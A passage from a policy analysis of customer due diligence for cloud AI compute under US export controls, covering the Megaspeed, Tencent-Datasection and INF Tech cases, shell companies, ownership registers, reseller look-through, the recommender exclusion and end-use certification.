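The records the newspaper described show a pledge, but not how much money changed hands or what Speedmatrix had promised in return. Culper Research, a short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation. The *Financial Times* separately reported in November 2026 that Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's major customers in Southeast Asia. Neither company answered *The Straits Times*' questions about their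 relationship.

If both reports are right, Alibaba was a customer with a financial interest in its supplier. That is far from showing that it owned or controlled Megaspeed, whose shares belong to a little-known Singaporean company, Swiftdata. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address, it found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata. Swiftdata's sole director, Tan Yong Pong, is also Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive. An ownership check on Megaspeed would have identified Swiftdata and its shareholders, and a control check would have identified Tan, but on the public evidence neither would have identified Alibaba.

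The source of the money for another purchase is also unclear. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* reports that MSFusion, a Malaysian subsidiary that had been dormant at the end of 2024, fell behind on RM225.9 million of payments for land in Johor, where it planned a data center. The seller gave it 14 days from 27 August to pay. By 9 September the seller's lawyers had received the full amount, but the seller didn't identify the source in its announcement. A bank doing enhanced due diligence would ask where the money came from, though there may be a good explanation.

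Megaspeed faces two separate accusations. One is that it helped send chips to China, which would break US export rules. The other is that Chinese companies remotely used its chips in Southeast Asia. BIS's earlier advice appeared to allow this, although BIS now disputes that for some cases. Apex's pledge doesn't prove either accusation.

In December 2025 Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The ministry responded that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that any visits were part of its regular monitoring, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Inspecting the servers couldn't have shown who financed them.

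Investigations are under way in at least three countries. US authorities began looking into Megaspeed in late 2024, and Bloomberg has reported that the Justice Department is investigating. Singapore's police confirmed an investigation in October 2025 and are examining whether servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that his country had not opened an investigation, but three days later his ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported Speedmatrix's chips. Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Some business partners had already acted, including Bridge Data Centres, which reportedly reassigned capacity meant for Megaspeed.

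Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director, left its board in 2023. In February 2026, Singapore barred her from re-entering the country because she had given investigators inaccurate information about her role at the company. A list of current directors would not have raised any question about her, and the substantial-control test would have depended on somebody describing her role truthfully.

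Megaspeed, now on the Entity List along with Speedmatrix, owns 99 percent of a cloud company in Indonesia and 99.99 percent of one in Thailand. While the affiliates rule is suspended, Megaspeed's listing doesn't automatically extend to these legally separate subsidiaries, so BIS would have to list them too. This gap matters less since the remote-access rule, because most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia and Thailand now need a license anyway.

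### How easy it is to get a shell company

Reporters and police have spent more than a year on Megaspeed, and most high-compute customers will never get that much scrutiny. A customer with something to hide might also use a simpler structure, such as a new company with a hired director. In many countries it can get one from a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for clients and often supplies their address and directors.

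Under international standards, corporate service providers should find out who their clients are. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 providers in 182 countries. They randomly varied the wording. Some emails came from an apparently low-risk customer, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money to avoid the identity requirements.

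Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra made them less likely. Many responded to emails with obvious warning signs much as they did to harmless ones.

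The percentages describe email replies, because the researchers stopped before buying any companies. Some firms that asked for no identification in their first email might have wanted a passport before filing the papers. Several countries have also tightened their rules since. But the wording of the emails was randomly assigned, which makes the comparisons between them fairly convincing. The firms' weak response to risk is the most relevant result for cloud computing, because enhanced due diligence only works if the person doing the check treats risky customers differently.

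*Banking Bad?*, a later and similar experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, used shell companies with different risk profiles to ask banks around the world about opening corporate accounts. The banks' answers depended surprisingly little on how risky the company should have looked. Again, a bank that gives a promising reply may still do its serious checks before opening an account.

A cloud provider shouldn't assume that the firm that formed a customer's company, or the bank that took its money, has already looked into the owners. A customer that can rent a large cluster can also easily afford to hide behind a shell company, since forming one typically costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

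These experiments measure only whether firms ask for identity documents. A hired director with a real passport would satisfy even the strictest firm in the sample without revealing who controls the company.

### What registers can confirm

The United States has never had a public register that is useful for checking a customer's answers. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, doesn't record shareholders in its public register. Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The original rule would have covered more than 30 million companies.

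In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. A federal appeals court held the act constitutional in December 2025, but the ruling didn't restore the reporting duty for American companies. Because FinCEN created the exemption by rule, it could reverse it with a new one.

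The change affected cloud providers less than it might appear, because FinCEN's database was never public and, apart from government agencies, was mainly meant for banks that had their customer's consent. Investigators lost the most, since they might have used it to look up the owner of a Delaware company after a cloud provider reported the company. Even the original reports did not always name a person. The version of the rule in Bradford Tax Institute's *31 CFR 1010 380d* let a company name an exempt firm in place of an individual who owned shares only through that firm.

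Other countries' registers are more helpful. Britain's is free to search and lists people who hold more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. If the Canadian start-up incorporated under federal law, a public register should list any individual with 25 percent or more, but many Canadian companies incorporate under provincial law. Singapore sells extracts that list a company's shareholders, which a reporter can use to trace Apex to Alibaba, but only the authorities can see its register of controllers.

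EU countries also have ownership registers. The EU's highest court ended general public access to them in 2022, and newer rules open them to people with a legitimate interest. A cloud provider about to do business with a customer can qualify if it wants to avoid money laundering or related crimes, but it might not if it only wants to know whether the customer has a Chinese parent company.

Each of these registers covers only one country. For the chain from Shenzhen to Norway, the provider would need records from Norway, Singapore and China, perhaps with translations, and would have to check that the dates matched. This might take a specialist a few days, which is a reasonable expense for a contract worth millions. Companies that sell ownership data have already done some of this work for well-known groups.

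Investment funds are harder to assess. Suppose a venture capital fund owns 35 percent of the Canadian start-up, and a Chinese insurer supplied 10 percent of the fund's money. The insurer then has a 3.5 percent stake in the start-up, which counts as "indirect ownership" in the customer checks even though investors in such funds normally have no say in how the fund votes. If the fund promised its investors confidentiality, the start-up itself might not know that the insurer has a stake.

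The provider could ask the fund's manager to certify in writing that no investor from a restricted country holds more than a stated share of the fund or has any right to choose the start-up's directors. A manager with a reputation to protect and other start-ups to finance would probably answer truthfully. If the manager were a two-month-old company at a formation agent's address, the certificate would be very weak evidence, and the provider would have good reason to insist on the investors' names.

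## Resellers and customers' customers

A company owned entirely by one Norwegian family would pass every ownership test, even if it rented 2,000 chips and gave a client in Shenzhen access to all of them the same day. To catch this, a provider needs look-through, which means checking whoever uses or benefits from the compute as well as the contracting customer.

The two checks can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a Chinese-owned reseller in Singapore rented only to local hospitals, look-through would find no customers of concern. The remote-access rule would still treat the reseller as restricted if its ultimate parent were headquartered in China.

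### From the chip seller to the final user

Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a neocloud, which installs them in a colocation operator's building. The neocloud rents 1,000 of them to a reseller, and the reseller rents 900 of those to a company training a model.

| Company | Its contract | What it sees of the usage | Does it know the final user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Sells the servers to the neocloud | Normally nothing after delivery | Only from the neocloud's records |
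| Colocation operator | Leases space and power to the neocloud | Electricity use | Probably not |
| Neocloud | Rents 1,000 chips to the reseller | Chip-hours, power, traffic between machines | Only if the reseller names it or the logins give it away |
| Reseller | Rents 900 chips to the final user | Its own account and billing records | Yes, by name |
| Final user | Rents from the reseller | Everything, including code and data | It is the user, but may be working for a client |

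The neocloud can at least see where logins come from when the final user connects directly to the machines, but if the reseller routes everyone through its own gateway, the neocloud sees only the reseller.

Shared capacity complicates this further. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that several customers may use the same machines and jobs may move between connected sites. If the final user is training the model for a client, the client may never log in, so no usage record would reveal it. The evidence would be in the contract or payments between the two companies.

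### How far the remote-access rule looks

In the preamble that Holland & Knight quotes, BIS extends the remote-access rule to permitted customers that train, help train or provide AI models for a restricted-country company.

Providing models is by far the broadest of these. A French company that rents 5,000 H100s from a neocloud to run a chatbot, and sells 40 subscriptions to a bank in Shanghai, is providing a model to a restricted-country company. If all 5,000 chips count, those subscriptions put the neocloud at more than six times the threshold. If only the bank's share of the usage counts, the total is probably less than one chip. The narrower reading makes more sense, because the threshold is supposed to measure the compute that restricted-country companies get. But it is hard to apply to training, which takes the same amount of compute whether one client or a thousand will use the model.

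The rule's license requirement may cover customers that its due diligence instructions to chip suppliers don't. National Law Review describes the required diligence as running "two layers deep", to the data center and its customers. In the example above, the server maker could collect complete information on the reseller and its owners without learning the final user's name, but it would still need a license if it had reason to know that the user was a restricted-country company renting more than the threshold. WilmerHale therefore expects suppliers to also need enhanced due diligence on "more attenuated customers".

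### Tencent in Japan and INF Tech in Indonesia

Chinese developers rent a lot of computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Two of the reported rentals are documented well enough to show who in the chain knew who the user was.

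Datasection is a Tokyo-listed company that used to sell data analytics and marketing services and now runs AI data centers. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that 30.5 billion of Datasection's 33.6 billion yen in revenue for the year to March 2026 came through one Tokyo intermediary, NauNau Japan. Datasection described the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud service providers but didn't name it, citing confidentiality obligations.

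In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that this customer was Tencent, the Chinese technology group. Wccftech quotes the newspaper as saying that the contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion and covered a significant portion of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *Barron's* also named Tencent, citing a person familiar with the matter. Asianet Newsable reports that when *Barron's* asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, he replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." The identification therefore rests on unnamed sources cited by two newspapers.

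Datasection almost certainly knows who the customer is, since it could describe the customer's business and had promised not to reveal the customer's name. The intermediary hid the user only from outsiders, so look-through would have revealed nothing new to Datasection, but it might have revealed a great deal to the companies selling it servers and to BIS. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian summary of the *Financial Times* report, adds that Datasection said the Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. It doesn't say whether either of them had heard Tencent's name.

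Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker. Aivres reportedly found INF Tech as a customer before the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks, with 2,304 Blackwell chips, for about $100 million. INF Tech signed the contract directly with Indosat, without a reseller, so Aivres and Indosat both knew who would use the chips. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received their shipments, but that doesn't establish whether Nvidia knew about INF Tech.

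It is less clear whether anyone else used the chips through INF Tech. Its founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the university reportedly had representatives at the negotiations. The report doesn't show that the university used the chips, and INF Tech said it does no research with military applications. A careful operator would still have asked who would use them. The answer wouldn't affect whether the remote-access rule applies, because INF Tech is itself a Shanghai company, but it could affect BIS's decision on a license.

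Both rentals were far above the threshold BIS later set. By National Law Review's per-chip figures, the 2,304 chips in Jakarta come to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. The first 5,000 chips Datasection ordered for its site near Osaka come to 180 million, or 15 times the threshold.

### Were the rentals lawful?

Both rentals appear to have been lawful under the advice BIS had published at the time. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Lawyers considered the Jakarta deal legal, according to Tom's Hardware, and the companies in the Japanese deal said they complied with all applicable laws. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the Japanese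 arrangement circumvention, but that does not necessarily mean it was illegal.

They look less safe under BIS's current reading of its 2023 rule, which depends on whether a restricted-country company used more than 50 percent of the data center's total compute. ServerNews describes Tencent as the only user of the Osaka site, which would put the site over that threshold. Whether the Jakarta site was also over it would depend on how much other computing Indosat was doing there. Even on this reading, the violation would be shipping the chips rather than renting them out, so the companies most at risk would be those that moved the chips knowing who would use them.

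Datasection has since cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89 percent, from 162.2 billion to 17.3 billion yen. UDN's *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及* reports that Datasection's big Chinese customer had slashed orders, but Datasection blamed delays at three data centers and slow progress on other projects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the new rule would probably affect the training schedule for its next models, which suggests Tencent had been relying on chips abroad. He doesn't appear to have mentioned Datasection.

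### Contract terms that pass down the chain

An operator can't insist on learning the final user's name unless its contract gives it that right. Katten advises data center owners to obtain statements from customers about how they will use the compute, including any model training, and to prohibit restricted-country use and resale. It also recommends rights to audit the customer and to suspend or end the service. An operator that deals with resellers would also want the contract to require them to disclose their sub-customers and to report when a large one joins or leaves.

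Audit rights are useful because the operator can compare the reseller's books with its own usage records. If a reseller used an average of 950 chips last month but its invoices to named customers account for only 300, its customer list is incomplete. The reseller could invent customers to fill the gap, but it would need matching false invoices and payments, and an auditor could phone some of the supposed customers.

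These terms bind only the reseller, because the neocloud has no contract with anyone further down the chain. The reseller therefore has to put the same duties into its own contracts, including the duty to pass them on. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that this may mean amending both the data center's agreements with its customers and those customers' agreements with their own customers.

The law firm's doubts about existing capacity contracts are understandable, because before November 2026 BIS's advice gave operators little reason to bargain for sub-customers' names, and resellers had a good commercial reason to keep them secret. A five-year contract signed in 2025 runs until 2030, and the customer can refuse to change it or demand a lower price in return. Datasection may have been better prepared than most because it could terminate its agreements if the US changed its rules on China,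 according to ServerNews. But the right to leave a deal doesn't help an operator that hasn't been told who the user is.

A reseller could protect its customer list by giving it to an outside auditor instead of the neocloud. The auditor could confirm that no restricted-country company is on the list and pass on names only if it finds a problem. Since BIS expects suppliers to be able to produce the details of the customer checks, the auditor would have to keep the full list for BIS.

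Suppliers and lenders can push operators to renegotiate. Nvidia reportedly told data center operators in November 2026 that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This condition is weak if operators look only at their direct customers, because they could then count NauNau, a Tokyo company, as Japanese. It is also much looser than BIS's threshold. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still satisfy Nvidia.

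Lenders have more reason to care about the final user, because repayment depends on that user continuing to pay. Katten suggests that lenders add export-control checks before lending and treat violations as grounds for default. In May 2026 Datasection was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to buy chips, subject to the investors' due diligence. A prospective lender would want to know who was behind 91 percent of Datasection's revenue.

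### A software company with thousands of customers

Look-through can become impractical if the provider applies it to everyone. Suppose a software company rents 3,000 H100s from a neocloud to run an AI assistant for 6,000 businesses. Those businesses have their own employees and clients, who also benefit from the compute, and the list changes every day. The software company can't name them all, and if it tried, the neocloud would receive a huge file that it couldn't verify and probably wouldn't read.

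This is a good argument against naming every beneficiary, but it doesn't justify exempting an intermediary like NauNau, which reportedly had one customer for nearly everything it bought. There are several ways to distinguish the two cases.

A materiality threshold would require a reseller to name only the sub-customers that use a substantial share of its chips. The software company has 3,000 chips, so at most three of its customers could each be using the 758 H100s needed to cross BIS's threshold. Even if it had to name every customer using at least 5 percent of its chips, or 150, there could be no more than 20 names. Its billing system could produce the list in minutes, and on most days the list would be empty. However, a restricted-country company could stay below a 758-chip threshold by taking 400 chips from each of two resellers. A lower threshold would make this harder.

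Another option is to look through only where a sub-customer has chips reserved for its sole use. Such a sub-customer can usually run whatever software it likes, much as if it had rented from the neocloud directly, while a business using the AI assistant can only send it requests. But a reseller could avoid this rule by moving its customer between shared machines every few hours. A better test would be whether the sub-customer can run its own code, on reserved or shared machines.

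Neither approach would identify a client that commissions a model but never uses the chips itself. The provider has to ask its customer whether the customer is training a model for someone else, and for whom. Even a company with 6,000 subscribers should be able to answer, because very few of them will have ordered their own model.

Banks deal with a similar problem in correspondent banking, where a large bank handles payments for a smaller foreign bank and that bank's customers. FATF standards require the large bank to assess the smaller bank, including its business, supervision and controls against money laundering, and to get senior management's approval. They don't generally require it to investigate each of the smaller bank's customers. The standards are stricter for "payable-through" accounts, which those customers can use directly. For these accounts, the large bank must be satisfied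 that the smaller one has checked the customers who use them and can provide the information on request.

The distinction also works well for computing. A neocloud could rely on the software company's checks for businesses that only use the assistant, and insist on access to customer records when a reseller's clients run their own code on the chips. However, the small bank has a license and a supervisor, while a compute reseller may have neither. Even supervised banks can fail badly. Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled about €200 billion for non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. The bank itself said much of that money was suspicious, and larger banks processed many of the dollar payments.

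A provider could reasonably rely on the customer checks of a hyperscaler that resells its chips and submits to independent audits. If the reseller is a newly formed broker with a single client, the provider should ask for the client's name and check that client as if it were a direct customer.

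## Declared purpose and end-use certification

Once a provider knows who will use its chips, it still has to ask what they will be used for. The answer can be a description, a promise or a signed certification. Proposals for cloud checks tend to call any of these a "statement of purpose", but the three have different consequences if the answer turns out to be wrong.

The Canadian start-up described its workload to the sales staff when it ordered its cluster. If it changes its plans, it normally doesn't have to explain the change to anyone.

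A promise covers future conduct. Most cloud contracts already include an acceptable use policy, in which the customer promises not to do things like attack other networks. A provider could add a promise not to train models for companies from restricted countries. A customer that breaks its promise can lose the service and may have to pay damages, but it hasn't necessarily lied, because it may have intended to keep the promise when it signed.

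A certification is a statement that a named officer signs as true, knowing that a false one carries a legal penalty. US export regulations forbid false statements to BIS, whether made directly or through another person, so a customer that lied to a data center could be liable if the lie reached BIS in a chip supplier's records. The regulations also treat statements to BIS as continuing, so whoever makes one must tell BIS about any material change of fact or intention.

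A person can be held liable for misstating a purpose, even though the purpose exists only in their head. In the 1885 English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, a company's directors had borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to alter buildings and buy horses and vans, when they really wanted to pay off pressing debts. The court held them liable, and one judge called the state of a man's mind "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". A state of mind is harder to examine, however, and a prosecutor usually needs emails or a witness to show what a customer intended when it signed.

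According to JD Supra, a license exception in BIS's AI Diffusion Rule would have required recipients of AI chips to certify that they accepted the exception's terms, and BIS would have received the certification within 30 days of shipment. BIS has since rescinded that rule. The remote-access rule relies instead on data centers to check their own customers, so providers will largely have to decide what to ask.

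### What a usable declaration would contain

A declaration of purpose is useful only if it is specific enough that it could be false. "AI research" is true of nearly every high-compute customer, so it gives the provider no useful information. The table shows what the Canadian start-up might write. Fine-tuning means further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces that developers divide the training data into.

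| Item | The start-up's answer | How the provider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and duration | 4,000 H100s for 12 months | Usage data, exactly |
| Type of work | Training for four months, then fine-tuning and inference | Usage data, approximately |
| Largest model | 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens | Usage data, as a rough test of plausibility |
| Who will benefit | Six named drug companies | Outside records: contracts, invoices, calls to the companies |
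| What the model is for | Predicting which molecules will bind to a protein | Not at all, beyond what the clients say they ordered |
| What happens to the model afterwards | The start-up keeps it and sells access | Not at all |
| Changes to report | Any new client, new type of work or larger model, before it starts | Later usage data and outside records, for some changes |

The provider can check some of these answers against each other before it provides any chips. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 for the start-up's model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 4,000 H100s would finish the training in about 46 days, so the declared model accounts for only an eighth of the order.

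There may be an innocent explanation. Developers spend a lot of compute on experiments and abandoned runs, and the start-up also needs chips to serve its clients. But a calculation that an engineer could do in five minutes has given the provider a precise question to ask, which it wouldn't have had if the start-up had written only "drug discovery".

Usage data doesn't distinguish every type of work. Training a large model usually uses thousands of chips together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while inference tends to rise and fall with user demand through the day. But fine-tuning is a kind of training, so a long fine-tuning job on many chips may look the same as training a new model.

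To check the beneficiaries, the provider can ask for the six contracts and phone the drug companies. This can confirm that the six are real clients, but it can't rule out a seventh client.

Nobody can check the last group of claims when the customer makes them, because they concern what people intend or will do later. A finished model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the start-up could download it in two minutes over a fast connection. The provider might notice the transfer, but it could be an ordinary backup. The start-up can then run the model on other machines or sell it without the provider seeing.

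A supplier's legal obligations sometimes depend on how the customer will use the model. Under separate BIS guidance, supplying chips may require a license if the supplier has "knowledge" that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A customer with such plans won't declare them, so the provider is more likely to learn of them from the client list or a careless email than from the declared purpose.

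### The exclusion for recommender systems

The remote-access rule also contains a purpose test. Restricted-country companies can use more than 12 million TPP without a license if they use it for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks which products an online shop displays or which video a social network plays next. BIS reasons that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". But a customer could use the same chips to train a language model the next day.

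According to Holland & Knight, the definition requires that the system rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content based on users' behavior, past transactions or the items' attributes, and that it be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this. WilmerHale adds that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content.

A Chinese online retailer might rent 2,000 H100s (about 32 million TPP) in Norway and declare that it will use them only to recommend products. The provider can confirm that the retailer exists and that its website recommends products. It can also see whether use of the chips rises during Chinese shopping hours and peaks on 11 November, when the country's biggest online sale takes place. These checks would show that the retailer runs a recommender system on some of the chips, but not that it uses all of them for that purpose.

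A provider that can't read the retailer's code can't confirm that the chips are "exclusively used" for the recommender, because that is a claim about every job on every chip. If the retailer trained a chatbot on 200 of the chips at night, when demand is low, it would break the condition, but the provider might mistake this for a routine update of the recommender.

The phrase "exclusively designed" is no easier to apply. A general-purpose language model can rank products but was not designed only for that, so a retailer that used one would seem to fall outside the exclusion. To tell whether a retailer's model was designed only to rank products, the provider would need the retailer's code or design documents.

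Changes in recommender technology are making the ban on generating content harder to apply, even though it looks like the clearest part of the definition. In 2025 Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described a recommender called OneRec that produces the codes of existing videos piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces words. It creates no new videos, so it may well meet the definition. Older recommenders spend much of their time looking up users and items in very large tables, which gives them a distinctive pattern of memory use. A system like OneRec is more similar to a language model, so measurements of chip activity would be less reliable for telling which of the two a customer was running.

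A provider could get much better evidence by changing what it sells. It could run the recommender itself, taking in the retailer's data and returning rankings, so that the retailer never had free use of the chips. Or an independent auditor could read the retailer's code, and the provider could allow only the approved version to run. Under both arrangements, the retailer would have to reveal its software and wait for approval whenever it changed the code, but it might accept this if it badly wanted 2,000 advanced chips.

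The exclusion also requires the exporter to file an online report with BIS. The exporter is the company furthest from the retailer's software, and it will be repeating what the data center passed on from the retailer.

Law firms' summaries leave it unclear how the exclusion applies to a data center that serves both a recommender and other customers. Holland & Knight describes the exclusion as covering computing power that the data center provides exclusively for a recommender, while WilmerHale says it applies when the data center provides computing power only for a recommender. Suppose the Norwegian site also rents 500 H100s to a Chinese chatbot developer. On the first reading, only those 500 chips count, and their total of about 8 million TPP is below the threshold. On the second, the retailer might lose its exclusion because of the chatbot. A provider with both kinds of tenant should ask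 BIS before relying on the first reading.

Despite these problems, the test is much better than a promise to use chips for "peaceful purposes". The definition is precise enough to punish a customer for violating it, even though the provider can't confirm in advance that the customer will comply. For example, a single internal message about its chatbot could prove the retailer's declaration false.

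### End-use statements for physical chips

Sellers of chips and servers have long asked buyers to say who will use the goods and where. Several criminal cases now give some idea of how well this works.

Singapore's largest case over alleged false end-user claims involves servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, prosecutors accuse three executives of the Aperia Group of conspiring to deceive the three manufacturers between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Aperia International instead sold 917 servers to two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, in 41 transactions. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which summarizes Singaporean news reports, puts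 the servers' value at more than $100 million.

In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an executive at both buyers, over the alleged proceeds of Aperia's fraud. He and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The allegations are unproven. Tom's Hardware notes that investigators haven't found that the servers reached China, and the Singaporean authorities don't claim that all of them contained Nvidia chips.

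The suppliers' paperwork doesn't seem to have exposed the alleged lies. The Straits Times attributes the investigation to an anonymous tip-off, while its later report, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, connects it to a US inquiry into how the Chinese developer DeepSeek got its chips. Both could be true. The servers had been changing hands for months before the investigation began.

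The statements became useful afterwards because they let prosecutors bring fraud charges without proving where the servers ended up. Reselling the servers might not have been a crime in Singapore, which has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But lying to a supplier is fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to IBTimes Singapore's *Singapore Charges 3, Including Chinese National*. The police have also stopped the disposal of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

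The case of another defendant, Li Ming, shows a weakness in the usual wording. He was charged in 2025 with falsely stating that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would be the "end-user". According to the later charges, he told Super Micro that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. A leasing company might honestly call itself the end user of a server, since it isn't selling the machine, without disclosing who will run software on it. A form for cloud providers or their customers should include a question about who will use the computing power.

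American cases follow a similar pattern. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a California exporter. According to the complaint, the paperwork for an order of about $28 million listed a customer in Singapore, but a US export control officer there couldn't confirm that the chips had arrived or find the customer at its stated address. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

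In the biggest case, in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Prosecutors allege that the group set up dummy servers to make inspectors believe the real ones were still in Southeast Asia. If that is true, even an inspection failed to expose a false end-use statement.

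We can't estimate how often buyers lie from these cases, because they include only the lies that somebody discovered. BIS's end-use checks could in principle help. A US official visits the recipient, before or after shipment, to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. BIS reported more than 1,500 checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time, but that total covers every kind of controlled product, and BIS doesn't appear to publish separate results for AI chips. It also chooses many of its targets because they look risky, so the share of checks that find problems would overstate how often ordinary buyers lie.

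Coverage is also thin. As late as 2025, BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. One officer can't visit every data center in Johor, let alone return to each one to recount the servers.

BIS has had some success in making companies submit to checks. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American exports to the company more difficult. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List. In August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese parties off the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them. The remote-access rule uses the same kind of pressure by treating a data center's failure to answer as a red flag.

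### What changes when the provider keeps the chips

The experience with physical chips applies directly to one part of cloud computing. When a data center tells a server maker who its tenants are, it is, like Aperia, a buyer making a statement about goods that the seller will soon no longer control.

The data center's own customer never takes possession of the chips, so it can't resell them or replace them with dummies. If it lies, the provider can cut off its access, which Dell couldn't do with a server it had sold to Aperia.

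Other parts of checking end use are harder in the cloud. An official who visits a warehouse mainly checks where the servers are, which a cloud provider already knows. Checking a cloud customer's end use means finding out what the servers are computing and for whom, and an inspector can't see that by walking between the racks. A cloud customer can also pass on access by sending someone a password, which is much easier than moving hardware. Superphi and NJ Global Financial needed deliveries and invoices for 917 servers.

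The provider can't repossess a model the customer has already trained, because the model is a file and anyone who has it can make more copies. Stolen servers, by contrast, break down and become obsolete, and investigators sometimes find them.

### Whether liars will simply lie

Voci's objection to relying on malicious actors to tell the truth also applies to purpose declarations. A company planning to train a model for a sanctioned client will write "drug discovery" on the form, as an honest customer might. The form then gives the provider false reassurance, and the effort honest customers spent completing it is wasted.

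One reply is that even a false declaration gives the provider something to compare with the customer's later activity. If a customer has declared only inference, three weeks of constant heavy traffic among all 4,000 chips gives the provider a reason to ask for an explanation. Without the declaration, the same traffic could pass for ordinary heavy use. Customers can try to avoid the mismatch by declaring the workload truthfully and lying only about the client or the purpose, but the provider then knows about the training.

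A false certification is also easier to punish than the conduct it conceals. The Singapore charges, for example, are based on what the accused told suppliers. In a cloud case, prosecutors might never find out what a client in Shenzhen did with a model, but they could use emails to show that the signatory knew about the client.

The objection also overlooks customers who have a worrying answer but aren't willing to lie about it. Tencent's reported rental in Japan seems to have been lawful at the time, so the companies had a reason to keep quiet but not to commit fraud. If the server supplier had asked them for a signed answer about the final user, they might well have given it or refused, and a refusal would have been informative too. Other customers haven't thought about the question. A French software company may not realize that training a model for a client in Shanghai matters until its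 finance director has to sign a form about it.

A provider can check later usage against a declared purpose only if the declaration is narrow, and customers prefer broad ones. "Training, fine-tuning and inference for commercial clients" covers almost anything a cluster can do, so almost no later usage could contradict it. Providers can refuse vague answers and insist on numbers, but this works less well for the largest AI companies, whose models are meant for general use. A company that trains a chatbot for 200 million people can't list everything they will do with it, so "general-purpose AI" is the honest answer. The provider would do better to ask when the company plans to start its next large training run and how big it will be.

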